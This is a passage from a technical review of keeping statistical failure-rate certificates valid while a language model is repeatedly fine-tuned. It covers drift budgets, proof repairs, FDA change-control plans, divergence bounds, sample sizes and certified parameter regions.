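A second assumption limits how far the frontier can move when the failure rate changes. If the threshold could take any value, the failure rate would equal α exactly at some point q̄_t. The assumption is that, around this point, the failure rate rises with the threshold at a slope of at least κ. The steeper the curve, the less the crossing point moves when the curve shifts up. With a slope of 0.5, a slack of one percentage point moves it down by at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 on the score scale.

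The actual frontier q*_t has to be one of the thresholds on the grid, so it lies at or just below q̄_t. Rounding down to the grid can cost up to one grid step, Δq. That gives their bound on how far the frontier can fall in one round:

q*_{t+1} ≥ q*_t − ξ_t/κ − Δq.

They also add up the slack over a whole epoch. A threshold that was safe when the epoch began can exceed α by at most this total, which they propose as the epoch's drift budget ν.

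The budget then appears in their main theorem. Let R_T be the share of failures among the N_T answers released up to round T, and let L_T stand for ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN_T + e), which grows extremely slowly. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all T at once,

R_T ≤ α + ν̄_T + c₁ · √(L_T/N_T) + c₂ · L_T/N_T.

The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on the deployment, but the theorem doesn't give their values. The last two terms allow for chance and shrink as releases accumulate. ν̄_T is the average drift budget over released answers. If 600 answers came from an epoch with a budget of one point and 200 from an epoch with a budget of three, ν̄_T is (600 · 0.01 + 200 · 0.03)/800, or 1.5 points. Unlike the terms for chance, ν̄_T shrinks only if later epochs have smaller budgets.

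The theorem accounts for drift by loosening the guarantee from α to α + ν. A companion theorem shows that drift can also lengthen certification. For what Khosravi and Huo call a drift-adjusted e-process, it bounds the expected wait by 4(ln(1/δ) + 1)/(η − ν)², where δ is the amount allotted to that threshold and epoch. A drift budget of half the margin quadruples this bound, which is close to the factor of 3.4 in the table. But the pseudocode doesn't adjust for drift, since its increment uses plain α in both the single-epoch algorithm and the version with resets. An operator who runs the published code therefore avoids the longer wait but can't promise a bound tighter than α + ν.

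### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem also requires that the frontier never fall within an epoch. Under that assumption, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the operator never deploys a threshold above the current frontier.

This makes the drift budget unnecessary. If the deployed threshold is never above the frontier, its failure rate is at most α on every round, so the expected increment is already zero or negative. The proof for a positive budget nevertheless assumes only that the expected increment is at most ν, and subtracts ν to bring that bound back to zero. The resulting inequality is true but weaker than the one with ν = 0, which holds under the same assumptions.

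Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20% and the drift budget is 3 percentage points. If the frontier never falls, the failure rate at the deployed threshold stays at or below 20%, so loosening the bound to 23%, as the theorem does, has no benefit. A budget is meant to cover changes such as a rise from 19% to 22% at a certified threshold, but that rise means the frontier has fallen below the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply. The proof freezes the process whenever the deployed threshold is unsafe, but then uses the assumption that the frontier never falls to conclude that the deployed threshold is never unsafe.

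In the version with resets, a fall of one grid step within an epoch can break the guarantee against false certification, although Khosravi and Huo write that the guarantee survives a fall of up to that size. Their proof doesn't support the claim, and a small example shows that it can't be right as stated. Suppose neighbouring thresholds at 0.30 and 0.37 have failure rates of 15% and 19%, and the operator deploys 0.37. An update raises the rates to 18% and 26%. The frontier has fallen by one step, from 0.37 to 0.30, but the operator is still releasing answers at 0.37, where 26% fail. Limiting the damage from a one-step fall would require a maximum slope, but the slope assumption sets a minimum.

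There is also a problem with the bound on the frontier's movement. To get the total downward movement over T rounds, they add up the bounds for single rounds, which gives

(total slack)/κ + (T − 1) · Δq.

The second term adds one grid step for every round after the first. If 15 thresholds were spaced evenly from 0 to 1, each step would be 1/14, so after 15 rounds the bound would allow the frontier to fall across the entire range. Over an epoch of 1,000 rounds, it would allow 999 steps on a grid that has only 14. The bound therefore cannot show that the frontier stays within one step.

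A related claim, that the number of frontier falls is at most the total slack divided by κ, does not account for the grid. If the failure rate at a threshold is exactly α, the slightest rise makes that threshold unsafe and moves the frontier down a full step. The rate could then recover and rise again any number of times, with almost no slack in total.

### Repairing the proof

All three problems have fairly simple repairs, which again follow from the definitions and not from a published source.

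The main theorem still holds if the drift budget replaces the no-fall assumption. The argument about the first safe round never needed that assumption. It shows that, except with probability δ, every certified threshold has had a round in the current epoch with a failure rate of at most α. Under the budget, the threshold's failure rate is then at most α + ν on every round of the epoch. Subtracting ν from the increment now matters, because the expected value might otherwise be positive instead of zero or negative. The rest of the published proof holds if the process freezes only when the rate at the deployed threshold exceeds α + ν, instead of α. The theorem keeps its formula, including the average-drift term, and now covers a frontier that falls.

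An operator who would rather limit the frontier's movement can deploy one step below the most permissive certified threshold. This threshold stays safe if the frontier never falls more than one step below any position it held earlier in the epoch. In the example, the operator would deploy 0.30 instead of 0.37, and the failure rate after the update would be 18%. This repair relies on monotonicity and reduces coverage somewhat for the whole epoch, whether or not the frontier falls.

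The grid term needs only a different order of calculation. The unrounded crossing point q̄_t falls by at most ξ_t/κ in each round, so over an epoch it falls by at most (total slack)/κ. Rounding to the grid once, at the end, costs one grid step in total:

q*_t ≥ q*_s − (total slack)/κ − Δq, for any rounds s < t of the epoch.

This bounds the net fall between two rounds, which is what a certificate needs. The sum of the falls can still be large if the frontier keeps going up and down. Even the repaired bound allows slightly more than one grid step whenever the slack is positive, so an operator relying on it would have to deploy at least two steps down. A budget stated directly in terms of the failure rate avoids both the slope and the grid.

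### The case for the published version

Khosravi and Huo list frontier stability among the conditions of their main theorem, and they say explicitly that their basic assumptions, a predictable pipeline and monotone risk, don't imply it. They describe safety as three separable layers. The first, the validity of each wealth process, requires only the correct order of operations. The second, protection against false certification, requires limited drift within an epoch, and they assign that job to the version with resets.

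Resets limit how long a stale certificate can last. But their schedule is fixed in advance, so if the frontier falls in the middle of an epoch, the unsafe threshold stays in force until the next reset.

An alternative is to define the epochs only in the analysis, with a boundary wherever the frontier falls, so that it never falls within an epoch. But the algorithm isn't given these boundaries, so it doesn't revoke its certificates or restart the wealth there, and a threshold certified before a fall remains deployed after it. The argument would work for an operator who could detect every fall immediately and reset.

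As their remaining defence, they report that a drift budget of zero was enough in all their live experiments, and that none of the 100 live replications exceeded its risk limit. In one of those experiments, with eight rounds of LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems each, they estimated that the frontier fell three times and that the slack totalled about 0.40. They take this as evidence that slack stays bounded, but eight rounds are too few to show whether the total would level off. If those eight rounds formed one epoch, their rule would set the drift budget at 0.40, and with a risk limit of 0.40 the theorem would allow a failure rate of 80%. The good results are more likely due to a comfortable margin at the deployed thresholds than to the theorem's protection.

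### Measuring drift from a fixed point

An operator who compares each update only with the version it replaces can let small increases in the failure rate add up. For example, if each update may raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point, 20 updates could raise it from 10% to 30%.

In practice some updates would help and others would hurt. If each moved the rate up or down by one point with equal probability, independently of the others, the total change after 20 updates would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. But a drift budget also has to hold in bad cases, and there is little reason to expect independence when the same training process produces every update. To keep 20 updates within a total budget of 3 points even if they all move the rate in the same direction, the operator would have to limit each to 0.15 points, a change far too small to detect in a few hundred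 answers.

Comparing every version with the first one in the epoch stops the tolerances from adding up. If each version's failure rate is within τ of the first version's, any two versions are within 2τ of each other. The drift budget is therefore 2τ, however many updates there are.

The tolerance has to limit changes in the failure rate in both directions. Suppose the operator only requires that no version be more than one point worse than the first, whose failure rate is 25%. Training lowers the rate to 10%, the threshold passes its test at a limit of 20%, and a later update brings the rate back to 25%. Every version satisfied the rule, but the certificate is no longer valid. A one-sided tolerance is enough if the operator keeps the model unchanged until the threshold is certified and then compares later versions with that model. The budget is then τ, provided the questions don't change.

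### Bio-creep

Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, in which a new drug passes if it is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, a series of drugs can pass even though each is slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether this gradual decline, called bio-creep, would also occur with software that its manufacturer keeps retraining.

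One simulation used a diagnostic classifier with two measures of quality: sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it that it clears. To win approval, an update had to be better than the reference version on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Two updates in a row therefore lose 1.25 points on both measures, even though each looks like a reasonable trade on its own.

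The policies differed in which version served as the reference. The table gives the averages over 50 simulated runs of 200 time steps.

| Policy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity | Versions approved, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 77.8% | 2.2 |
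| Compare with all approved versions, with a shared error budget | 77.8% | 78.1% | 2.0 |

Both measures lost about 7 points when each update was compared with the last approved version, although the policy tested each update at the usual 5% level. Most of the loss built up because each test covered a single update and no test covered the total change, rather than because of statistical mistakes.

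A second simulation showed the weakness of comparing updates only with the first version. The proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately worsened and improved in stretches of ten. The first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once the software had improved, an update could be much worse than the current version and still beat the first. This policy approved 43 versions and ended at 74.9%. Comparing with all approved versions ended at 79.9%, and comparing with the last one ended slightly higher, at 80.1%. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations, which no single reference version did, and it corresponds to the "any two rounds" in the definition of the drift budget.

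That policy can delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% under a policy of comparing each proposal with the last version, although both finished at about 80%. It can also fail when the world changes along with the software. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, updates that looked better when tested turned out worse later. Sensitivity ended at 63.3%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.3%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), states that the earlier error control holds only if the data distribution stays the same over the whole period.

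The simulations measured sensitivity and specificity rather than selective risk, and some were designed to defeat the policies. They show that creep can happen even when each test is sound, but they can't be used to estimate how fast a hospital's model would decline. Feng and colleagues also concluded that no automatic policy they studied could control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy, which is much like dividing a deployment into epochs.

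### The US rules on planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must settle the same question of reference for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A provision Congress enacted in December 2022 allows the manufacturer to instead get a predetermined change control plan authorised with the device, and then make the planned changes without further submissions.

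FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. In a webinar on the previous edition, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said the manufacturer should compare each modified version with the unmodified version and show that the device remains as safe and effective as the unmodified version when each new change goes in. The manufacturer should also assess the collective impact of all the planned changes, which comparisons between neighbouring versions would miss.

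The statute also fixes the reference point for later devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate, so a manufacturer can't use a version that has drifted under one plan as the starting point for the next device.

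One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancerous lesions. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't fall below a level set in advance. The retrained system processes images 20% faster and its analytical performance is statistically equivalent to the baseline, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The floor on sensitivity and specificity works like a risk limit because it stays the same no matter how many updates came before.

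These rules protect against bio-creep, but they have a weakness that appeared in the second simulation. If a device is compared only with its unmodified version, it could improve for a year and then lose all its gains without falling below that reference. A drift budget for a release threshold has to be stricter, because the evidence behind the certificate may come from when the model was at its best.

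The plans also suit occasional, specified changes better than continuous training. FDA officials recommended that a plan include a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can verify, and suggested boundaries or guardrails for automatic updates. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that, according to an FDA official, the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices with generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

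A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission, and any plan authorised with the modified device takes that version as its reference. Each new epoch similarly moves the reference point for a release threshold, but the operator has to certify the threshold again each time, and the test compares its failure rate with α − ν, not with the previous epoch's rate. Small rises can still add up, for example to 20 points if the rate rises by one point in each of 20 epochs. But once the rate has risen past α − ν and stays there, the threshold has at most its allotted error probability of being certified in any later epoch. The operator then has to move to a stricter threshold or stop releasing answers, so a slow decline reduces coverage instead of breaching the contract.

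## Measuring how far an update moves the error rate

An operator can quantify the drift budget ν in two ways. One is to measure how much the old and new models' answers differ, then calculate the largest change in failure rate that this difference allows. This needs no verdicts, but the bound is usually too loose to use. The other is to run both models on test questions and compare their failure rates. This measures the change in failure rate directly, but can take thousands of answers.

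### From the distance between models to the failure rate

For a given question, each version of the model gives every possible answer y some probability. The total variation distance between two versions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ · Σ |P_new(y) − P_old(y)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two versions of the model on a question is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The answers that fail the verifier are one such set, so the failure rate on that question can change by at most TV. The overall failure rate can therefore change by at most the average TV over questions.

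Suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the old model and 55%, 30% and 15% under the new one. The total variation distance is 0.05. If only the third answer fails the verifier, the failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, which is the largest change the bound allows.

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice operators estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

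KL = Σ P_old(y) · ln(P_old(y)/P_new(y)).

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over answers that the old model writes, in units called nats. To estimate it, the operator samples answers from the old model and computes the probability of each under both versions. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

In the three-answer example, the divergence is 0.0117 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 7.6 percentage points, while the actual change is 5.

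A divergence of 0.01 nats per response allows the error rate to change by up to √0.005 = 0.0707, or about 7 points. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures in a worked case. A change of 7 points is large for a certificate. In the example with a 20% limit and a true failure rate of 10%, a budget of that size raises the wait from 155 gated rounds to about 1,330.

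Yet 0.01 nats is a very small divergence for a whole response. A response's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so a 500-token answer stays within 0.01 nats only if its tokens average at most 0.00002 nats each. At 0.0001 nats per token, a 4,096-token response reaches 0.41 nats, and the bound grows to 45 points.

*TMS* (2026), which studies forgetting during fine-tuning, bounds the change in a score between 0 and 1 by √(2·KL), or 14 points at 0.01 nats. This bound is correct but twice as large as necessary, because such a score can't change by more than TV, which is at most √(KL/2).

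The operator can also do better than Pinsker's inequality by using the starting failure rate. Sorting answers into passes and failures can't increase the divergence between the two models. If the old failure rate is 10% and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the new rate p must therefore satisfy

0.1 · ln(0.1/p) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.01,

which puts it at 14.8% or less. The largest possible rise is then 4.8 points instead of 7.

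The estimate of the divergence also has to be reliable. An average of 0.01 nats could mean that one question in a hundred has changed by a full nat and the rest not at all. A sample of 100 questions would have a 37% chance of including none of the changed questions. Li and colleagues also describe an error that arises because the software that serves a model computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. The operator should therefore compare the versions as they are served to users.

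### What the release gate does to the bound

These bounds apply to the failure rate over all answers, but a certificate concerns the failure rate among released ones. A short argument from the definitions extends the bound. Let r_old and r_new be the selective risks, c the old model's coverage, A the release indicator and F the failure indicator. The quantity A · (F − r_new) averages zero under the new model and c · (r_old − r_new) under the old one. Its values span a range of length 1, so the two averages differ by at most TV. Dividing by c gives

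|r_new − r_old| ≤ TV/c.

The same argument works with the new model's coverage, so the operator can use the larger of the two coverages. If both versions release 40% of answers, a distance of 0.0707 means the selective risk can move by up to 17.7 percentage points.

The distance must also cover everything that determines the score. Under self-consistency, this means all the sampled answers, because an update can make samples agree more often without changing the majority answer, as the earlier one did. With five samples per question, a divergence of 0.01 nats per sample becomes 0.05 nats per question. The distance can then be as large as 0.158, and at 40% coverage the selective risk could move by 39.5 points. A drift budget of one point would require a divergence of no more than about 0.0000064 nats per sample.

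If the score is the likelihood the model assigns to its own answer, even this isn't enough, because the update also changes the scoring rule. The bound holds only if the operator computes the scores with a fixed copy of the old model.

### Adding up several updates

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version to the last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbouring versions. Eight updates of 0.01 nats each can therefore move the overall failure rate by up to 8 · 7.07, or about 57 percentage points.

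KL divergence can grow faster than the sum of the individual updates. When small updates all push in the same direction, the divergence from the first version grows roughly with the square of their number, so eight updates of 0.01 nats each can reach about 0.64 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound of 57 points again. Adding the eight divergences would give 0.08 nats and a bound of √0.04, or 20 points, which is too low. As with failure rates, comparing every version with the first one in the epoch prevents this error. If each stays within 0.01 nats of the first, the rates of any two versions are within about 14 points of each other.

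### Measured divergence under fine-tuning

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then estimated each trained model's divergence from its starting model on 100 examples. They don't state the unit of divergence, so the table assumes nats per response. It also shows the largest change in overall failure rate that Pinsker's inequality would allow after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

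| Model | Training task | KL after GRPO | Change allowed after GRPO | KL after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instructions | 2.6 | no limit | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Knowledge | 4.1 | no limit | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | 70.6 | no limit | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Instructions | 1.5 | 87 points | 47.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Knowledge | 0.4 | 45 points | 9.2 |
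| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic | 34.9 | no limit | 846.6 |

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the change in the error rate. These figures are for whole training runs of two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples, so a weekly adapter update would presumably move a model much less. But since distances add up, many small updates could move the model just as far.

Reinforcement learning moved the models less than supervised fine-tuning did in every case. In the six GRPO runs, average accuracy on tasks outside the training fell by at most 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues measured the divergence on different tasks, so this result doesn't test the bound, but it suggests that a large divergence can come with little change in accuracy elsewhere.

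In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across their runs. In one pair of runs on the 1B Llama model, the run with a divergence of 52.4 lost 6.9 points on other tasks, while the run with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6. An operator could reasonably treat a jump in KL as a warning, but neither result bounds the failure rate at a threshold.

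Other measurements are further removed from the failure rate. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to compare a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model token by token with versions trained by reinforcement learning. This shows where in a text the predictions differ, but the token values don't simply sum to a divergence for the whole response. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the adapter weights. At small learning rates, reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of the LoRA update much faster than supervised fine-tuning did. Weights are a poor guide to behaviour, though. Shenfeld and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the size of the weight change and forgetting.

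Khosravi and Huo report that calibration improved over their eight rounds of LoRA training on mathematics problems. The expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy) fell from 0.073 to 0.050, and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the stated confidence) fell from 0.188 to 0.177. Both are averages over all answers, so they can hide a large error at the scores that matter. If confidence is off by 50 percentage points on a tenth of the answers and exact on the rest, the expected calibration error is still only 0.05.

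### Conformal bounds for data that drift

Total variation also appears in a well-known result on conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers meant to contain the right one with probability 1 − α. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage when the data aren't exchangeable. (Coverage here means the chance that the set contains the right answer, not the share of questions answered.) The operator gives each calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. Then

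loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i · TV(Z, Z^i) / (1 + Σ w_i),

where Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Z^i is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, TV(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between case i and the new case.

With 100 equally weighted cases from the old model and one update of distance 0.0707, the weighted bound is 14 points. A direct argument gives a bound of 7 points, because the old threshold is already fixed and only the new case has changed. The weighted bound is more useful when the calibration cases come from several versions of the model, since the operator can give recent cases more weight.

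Suppose each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next, so the weights add up to about 100 cases' worth of data. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per question, the loss is at most 2 · 0.0001/0.01, or 2 points. If it changed suddenly k questions ago, by any amount, the loss is at most 0.99^k, which is 13 points after 200 questions and 1 point after 459. For a hospital that gets 200 questions a week and updates its model weekly, this bound would never fall below 13 points. Faster-fading weights would lower the bound but leave fewer effective cases for setting the threshold.

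The weights don't reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also notes. Khosravi and Huo group the method with those that reweight by an estimated density ratio, but Barber and colleagues require fixed weights and estimate no ratio. Khosravi and Huo's objection that such guarantees don't hold for every round simultaneously still applies. The guarantee is also for the coverage of a prediction set, not for selective risk.

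Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version of the bound that uses only the distance between the scores, which can be far smaller than the distance between the raw data. Similarly, for a release gate, only the distance between the old and new distributions of scores and verdicts matters. If an update rewords every answer but leaves every score and verdict the same, the total variation between the texts may be close to 1 even though this distance is zero. To estimate this distance, the operator needs verdicts on the new model's answers.

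### Comparing failure rates directly

With those verdicts, the operator can skip the distance and compare the selective risks. The following sample sizes come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, has an 80% chance of detecting the stated rise, and uses separate questions for each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

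| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Released answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 2.5% | 3.5% | 4,600 |

If the gate releases 40% of answers, detecting a rise in the error rate among released answers from 10% to 12% takes about 9,600 questions per version, which yield about 3,840 released answers. The hospital releases about 100 answers a week, so it would need 38 weeks of traffic for each version. It could instead run both versions on stored questions that neither has trained on.

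To support a drift budget, the operator must also show that any rise in the error rate is smaller than the budget. Failing to detect a rise doesn't show this. With 500 released answers per version and 10% failures in both, the measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points. For a budget of 2 points, the upper end of the interval must be below 2. If the update changed nothing, about 2,800 answers per version give an 80% chance of that, using a one-sided 5% test. If it raised the rate by one point, which is within budget, the same chance requires about 11,600 answers per version. The certificate's error probability δ must include the chance that the interval is wrong, both for this comparison and for each further one.

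Certifying the new version from scratch can take far fewer rounds than measuring drift. In the worked example it takes about 155 gated rounds, because the test only has to distinguish 10% from 20%. Measuring drift after every update therefore makes little sense when the margin is wide. It is better to measure drift over a series of past updates and use that record to set the budget, provided future updates resemble past ones. The record also does not cover changes in the mix of questions.

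### What pairing saves

The operator needs fewer questions if both versions get the same ones. Questions on which the verdicts agree then cancel out, and only the disagreements add noise. The next table shows how many shared questions are needed to detect a net rise of 2 points, with the same test level and power, if both versions release every answer.

| Questions on which the verdicts differ | Shared questions needed |
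|---|---|
| 19.6% (the versions fail independently) | 3,840 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 4% | 780 |
| 2% (every changed verdict is for the worse) | 390 |

A small LoRA update probably leaves most verdicts unchanged, so comparing the model before and after the update on the same questions could reduce the testing needed by a factor of two to five. Random sampling limits this reduction, because if a model has an even chance of failing a question, two runs of the same model disagree on it half the time. Taking the majority verdict over several samples per question reduces sampling noise.

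With a gate, the two versions may release answers to different questions. The operator should therefore keep every question, compute each version's selective risk on its own releases, and get a confidence interval by resampling whole questions together with both versions' results. Comparing only the questions that both versions release can miss the drift altogether. In the update that made samples agree more often, nothing changed on the answers that both versions released, and the whole 12.5-point rise in selective risk came from newly released answers.

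### The published live estimate

Khosravi and Huo give the only published estimate of drift at a release frontier under live training. They estimate a total slack of about 0.40 over eight rounds of 100 mathematics problems, which would loosen their bound to 80%. Between rounds, they trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 50 steps, using the correct solutions from the previous round. The estimated frontier fell at rounds 2, 4 and 6.

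They advise starting with a budget of zero and raising it when the drift estimate exceeds the score's calibration gap. If the eight rounds count as one epoch, the estimate of 0.40 is far above the reported calibration errors of 0.050 to 0.073, so by this rule they should have raised the budget, but they kept it at zero.

Much of the 0.40 may be noise, however. The model's accuracy in the eight rounds was 47%, 56%, 43%, 52%, 40%, 52%, 48% and 52%. If the numbering starts at zero, as in their experiment on the medical exam benchmark HEAD-QA, the three frontier falls came in exactly the three rounds when accuracy fell. A chi-square test, which is not in their paper, asks whether eight samples from a model with constant accuracy would vary this much. The average is 48.75%, and the statistic is

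Σ (correct answers − 48.75)² / (100 · 0.4875 · 0.5125) = 197.5/24.98 ≈ 7.9,

on 7 degrees of freedom. An unchanged model would produce at least this much variation about 34% of the time. The gap between the best and worst rounds is 16 points, and eight samples of 100 from an unchanged model would show a gap of about 14 on average.

Adding up the slack makes the noise worse, because the sum includes every rise in the failure rate but doesn't subtract the falls. Suppose a fixed threshold releases 50 answers per round and its true failure rate is always 40%. The observed rate has a standard deviation of about 7 points per round. Over seven transitions, the apparent rises add up to about 27 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A total of 40 points would be somewhat high but not remarkable. Estimating the frontier from the same noisy data could push the total higher.

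These results don't show that the model stayed the same. The chi-square test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true accuracies varied between rounds with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Average accuracy was 49.5% in the first four rounds and 48.0% in the last four, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 7 points either way. The selective risk at a threshold can also change while overall accuracy stays the same. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no drift or several points of drift near the frontier, and it doesn't justify a budget of either 0 or 0.40.

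A fixed set of test problems would give a better estimate. Khosravi and Huo's live protocol draws unseen problems each round, so differences in difficulty mix with differences between models. An operator who ran all eight versions on the same 1,960 problems could detect a 2-point change in overall failure rate between two versions whose verdicts differ on 10% of the problems. That would take about 15,700 verdicts instead of 800, and detecting a change among released answers only would take even more.

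## Restricting training so that a certificate survives

Measuring the drift from one update can take thousands of answers, and the measurement doesn't cover the next update. An operator could instead prove, before any training, that every model in some region of parameter space meets the limit, and then restrict training to that region. The proof would hold for any number of updates, and it would bound the failure rate itself, whereas a drift budget bounds only the change in that rate.

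### Locally invariant domains

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a locally invariant domain as a connected set of parameter settings that includes the current model and in which every setting has an expected loss of at most a chosen limit. The loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A set containing only the current model may qualify, but it permits no training, so the aim is to find a large domain.

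In the experiments, the region is a box, which gives each parameter its own lower and upper limit. The method checks a box with interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take for a given input, then uses those ranges to do the same for each later layer up to the output. The classification is certain if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

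Suppose an input has two features with values 1 and 2. The weights for class A are 3 and 1, which gives a score of 5, and the weights for class B are 1 and 1, which gives 3. If every weight may move by up to 0.2, each score can move by up to 0.2 · (1 + 2) = 0.6. A then scores at least 4.4 and B at most 3.6, so A has the higher score everywhere in the box. If every weight may move by up to 0.4, A could fall to 3.8 and B could rise to 4.2, so the check fails.

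The search for a large box maximises

size of the box + λ · (limit − average worst-case loss),

where λ is a price on breaking the limit. It alternates between adjusting the box to increase this total and adjusting λ, which rises when the worst-case loss is over the limit and falls when it is under. (The update equations printed in the paper have both signs reversed and would shrink the box if taken literally.) Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. A final check then uses accuracy itself.

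Any training method can work inside the finished box. After each step, the operator moves every parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If a weight may lie between 2.8 and 3.2 and a training step moves it to 3.5, the operator resets it to 3.2. To protect several earlier tasks, the operator keeps the parameters inside the intersection of those tasks' boxes.

### From a fixed sample to new inputs

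Interval bounds apply only to the inputs in a sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to extend the guarantee to new inputs, which a certificate has to cover. With 1,000 cases and an error probability of 0.05, the worst-case loss on the sample has to be at least 3.9 percentage points below the limit.

This correction covers every model in the box at once, because the box's worst-case loss on each case is a single number between 0 and 1. As with choosing among candidate models, the correction is valid only if the box was chosen without using those 1,000 cases. The paper calls for a held-out evaluation set, but its pseudocode for continual learning passes the task's training sample to the box search. The Split-MNIST runs also saved a box every 20 steps of a 200-step search, and certifying all ten boxes together would raise the correction to 5.1 points.

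Under a 5% cap like the hospital's, Hoeffding's inequality would allow 11 worst-case failures in 1,000 cases, while an exact binomial test, like the one in Learn then Test, would allow 38. Both methods assume that new questions come from the same distribution as the sample, so a box protects against changes in the model but not in the questions.

### Experiments with small classifiers

The largest networks that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full were small image classifiers. For Split-MNIST, they divided the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned the tasks in turn. For Split-CIFAR10, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task, then froze it and continued training only the classifier on top. Accuracy was broadly competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, though on one version of Split-CIFAR10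 the guaranteed accuracy was below the accuracy those methods achieved.

The language experiments trained an even smaller part of the model. The researchers trained one linear layer on frozen text embeddings from five models, including OpenAI's 3-large and Voyage-3, to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset. They certified a box for that layer, then adapted the layer to five other hate-speech datasets. The box guaranteed a non-trivial accuracy on Jigsaw in each case but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the new datasets. A similar experiment adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages, again without changing the language model.

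A certified box can exclude every good model for the next task. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, where the network must tell apart all the digits seen so far, training inside an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for the second task, and widening the box for the rest, raised accuracy to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over 15 runs. This required having sample data from that task before computing the box. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

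The method needed little computation at this scale. Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box search, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Bounding the outputs for one box takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

### Certified policies in SafeAdapt

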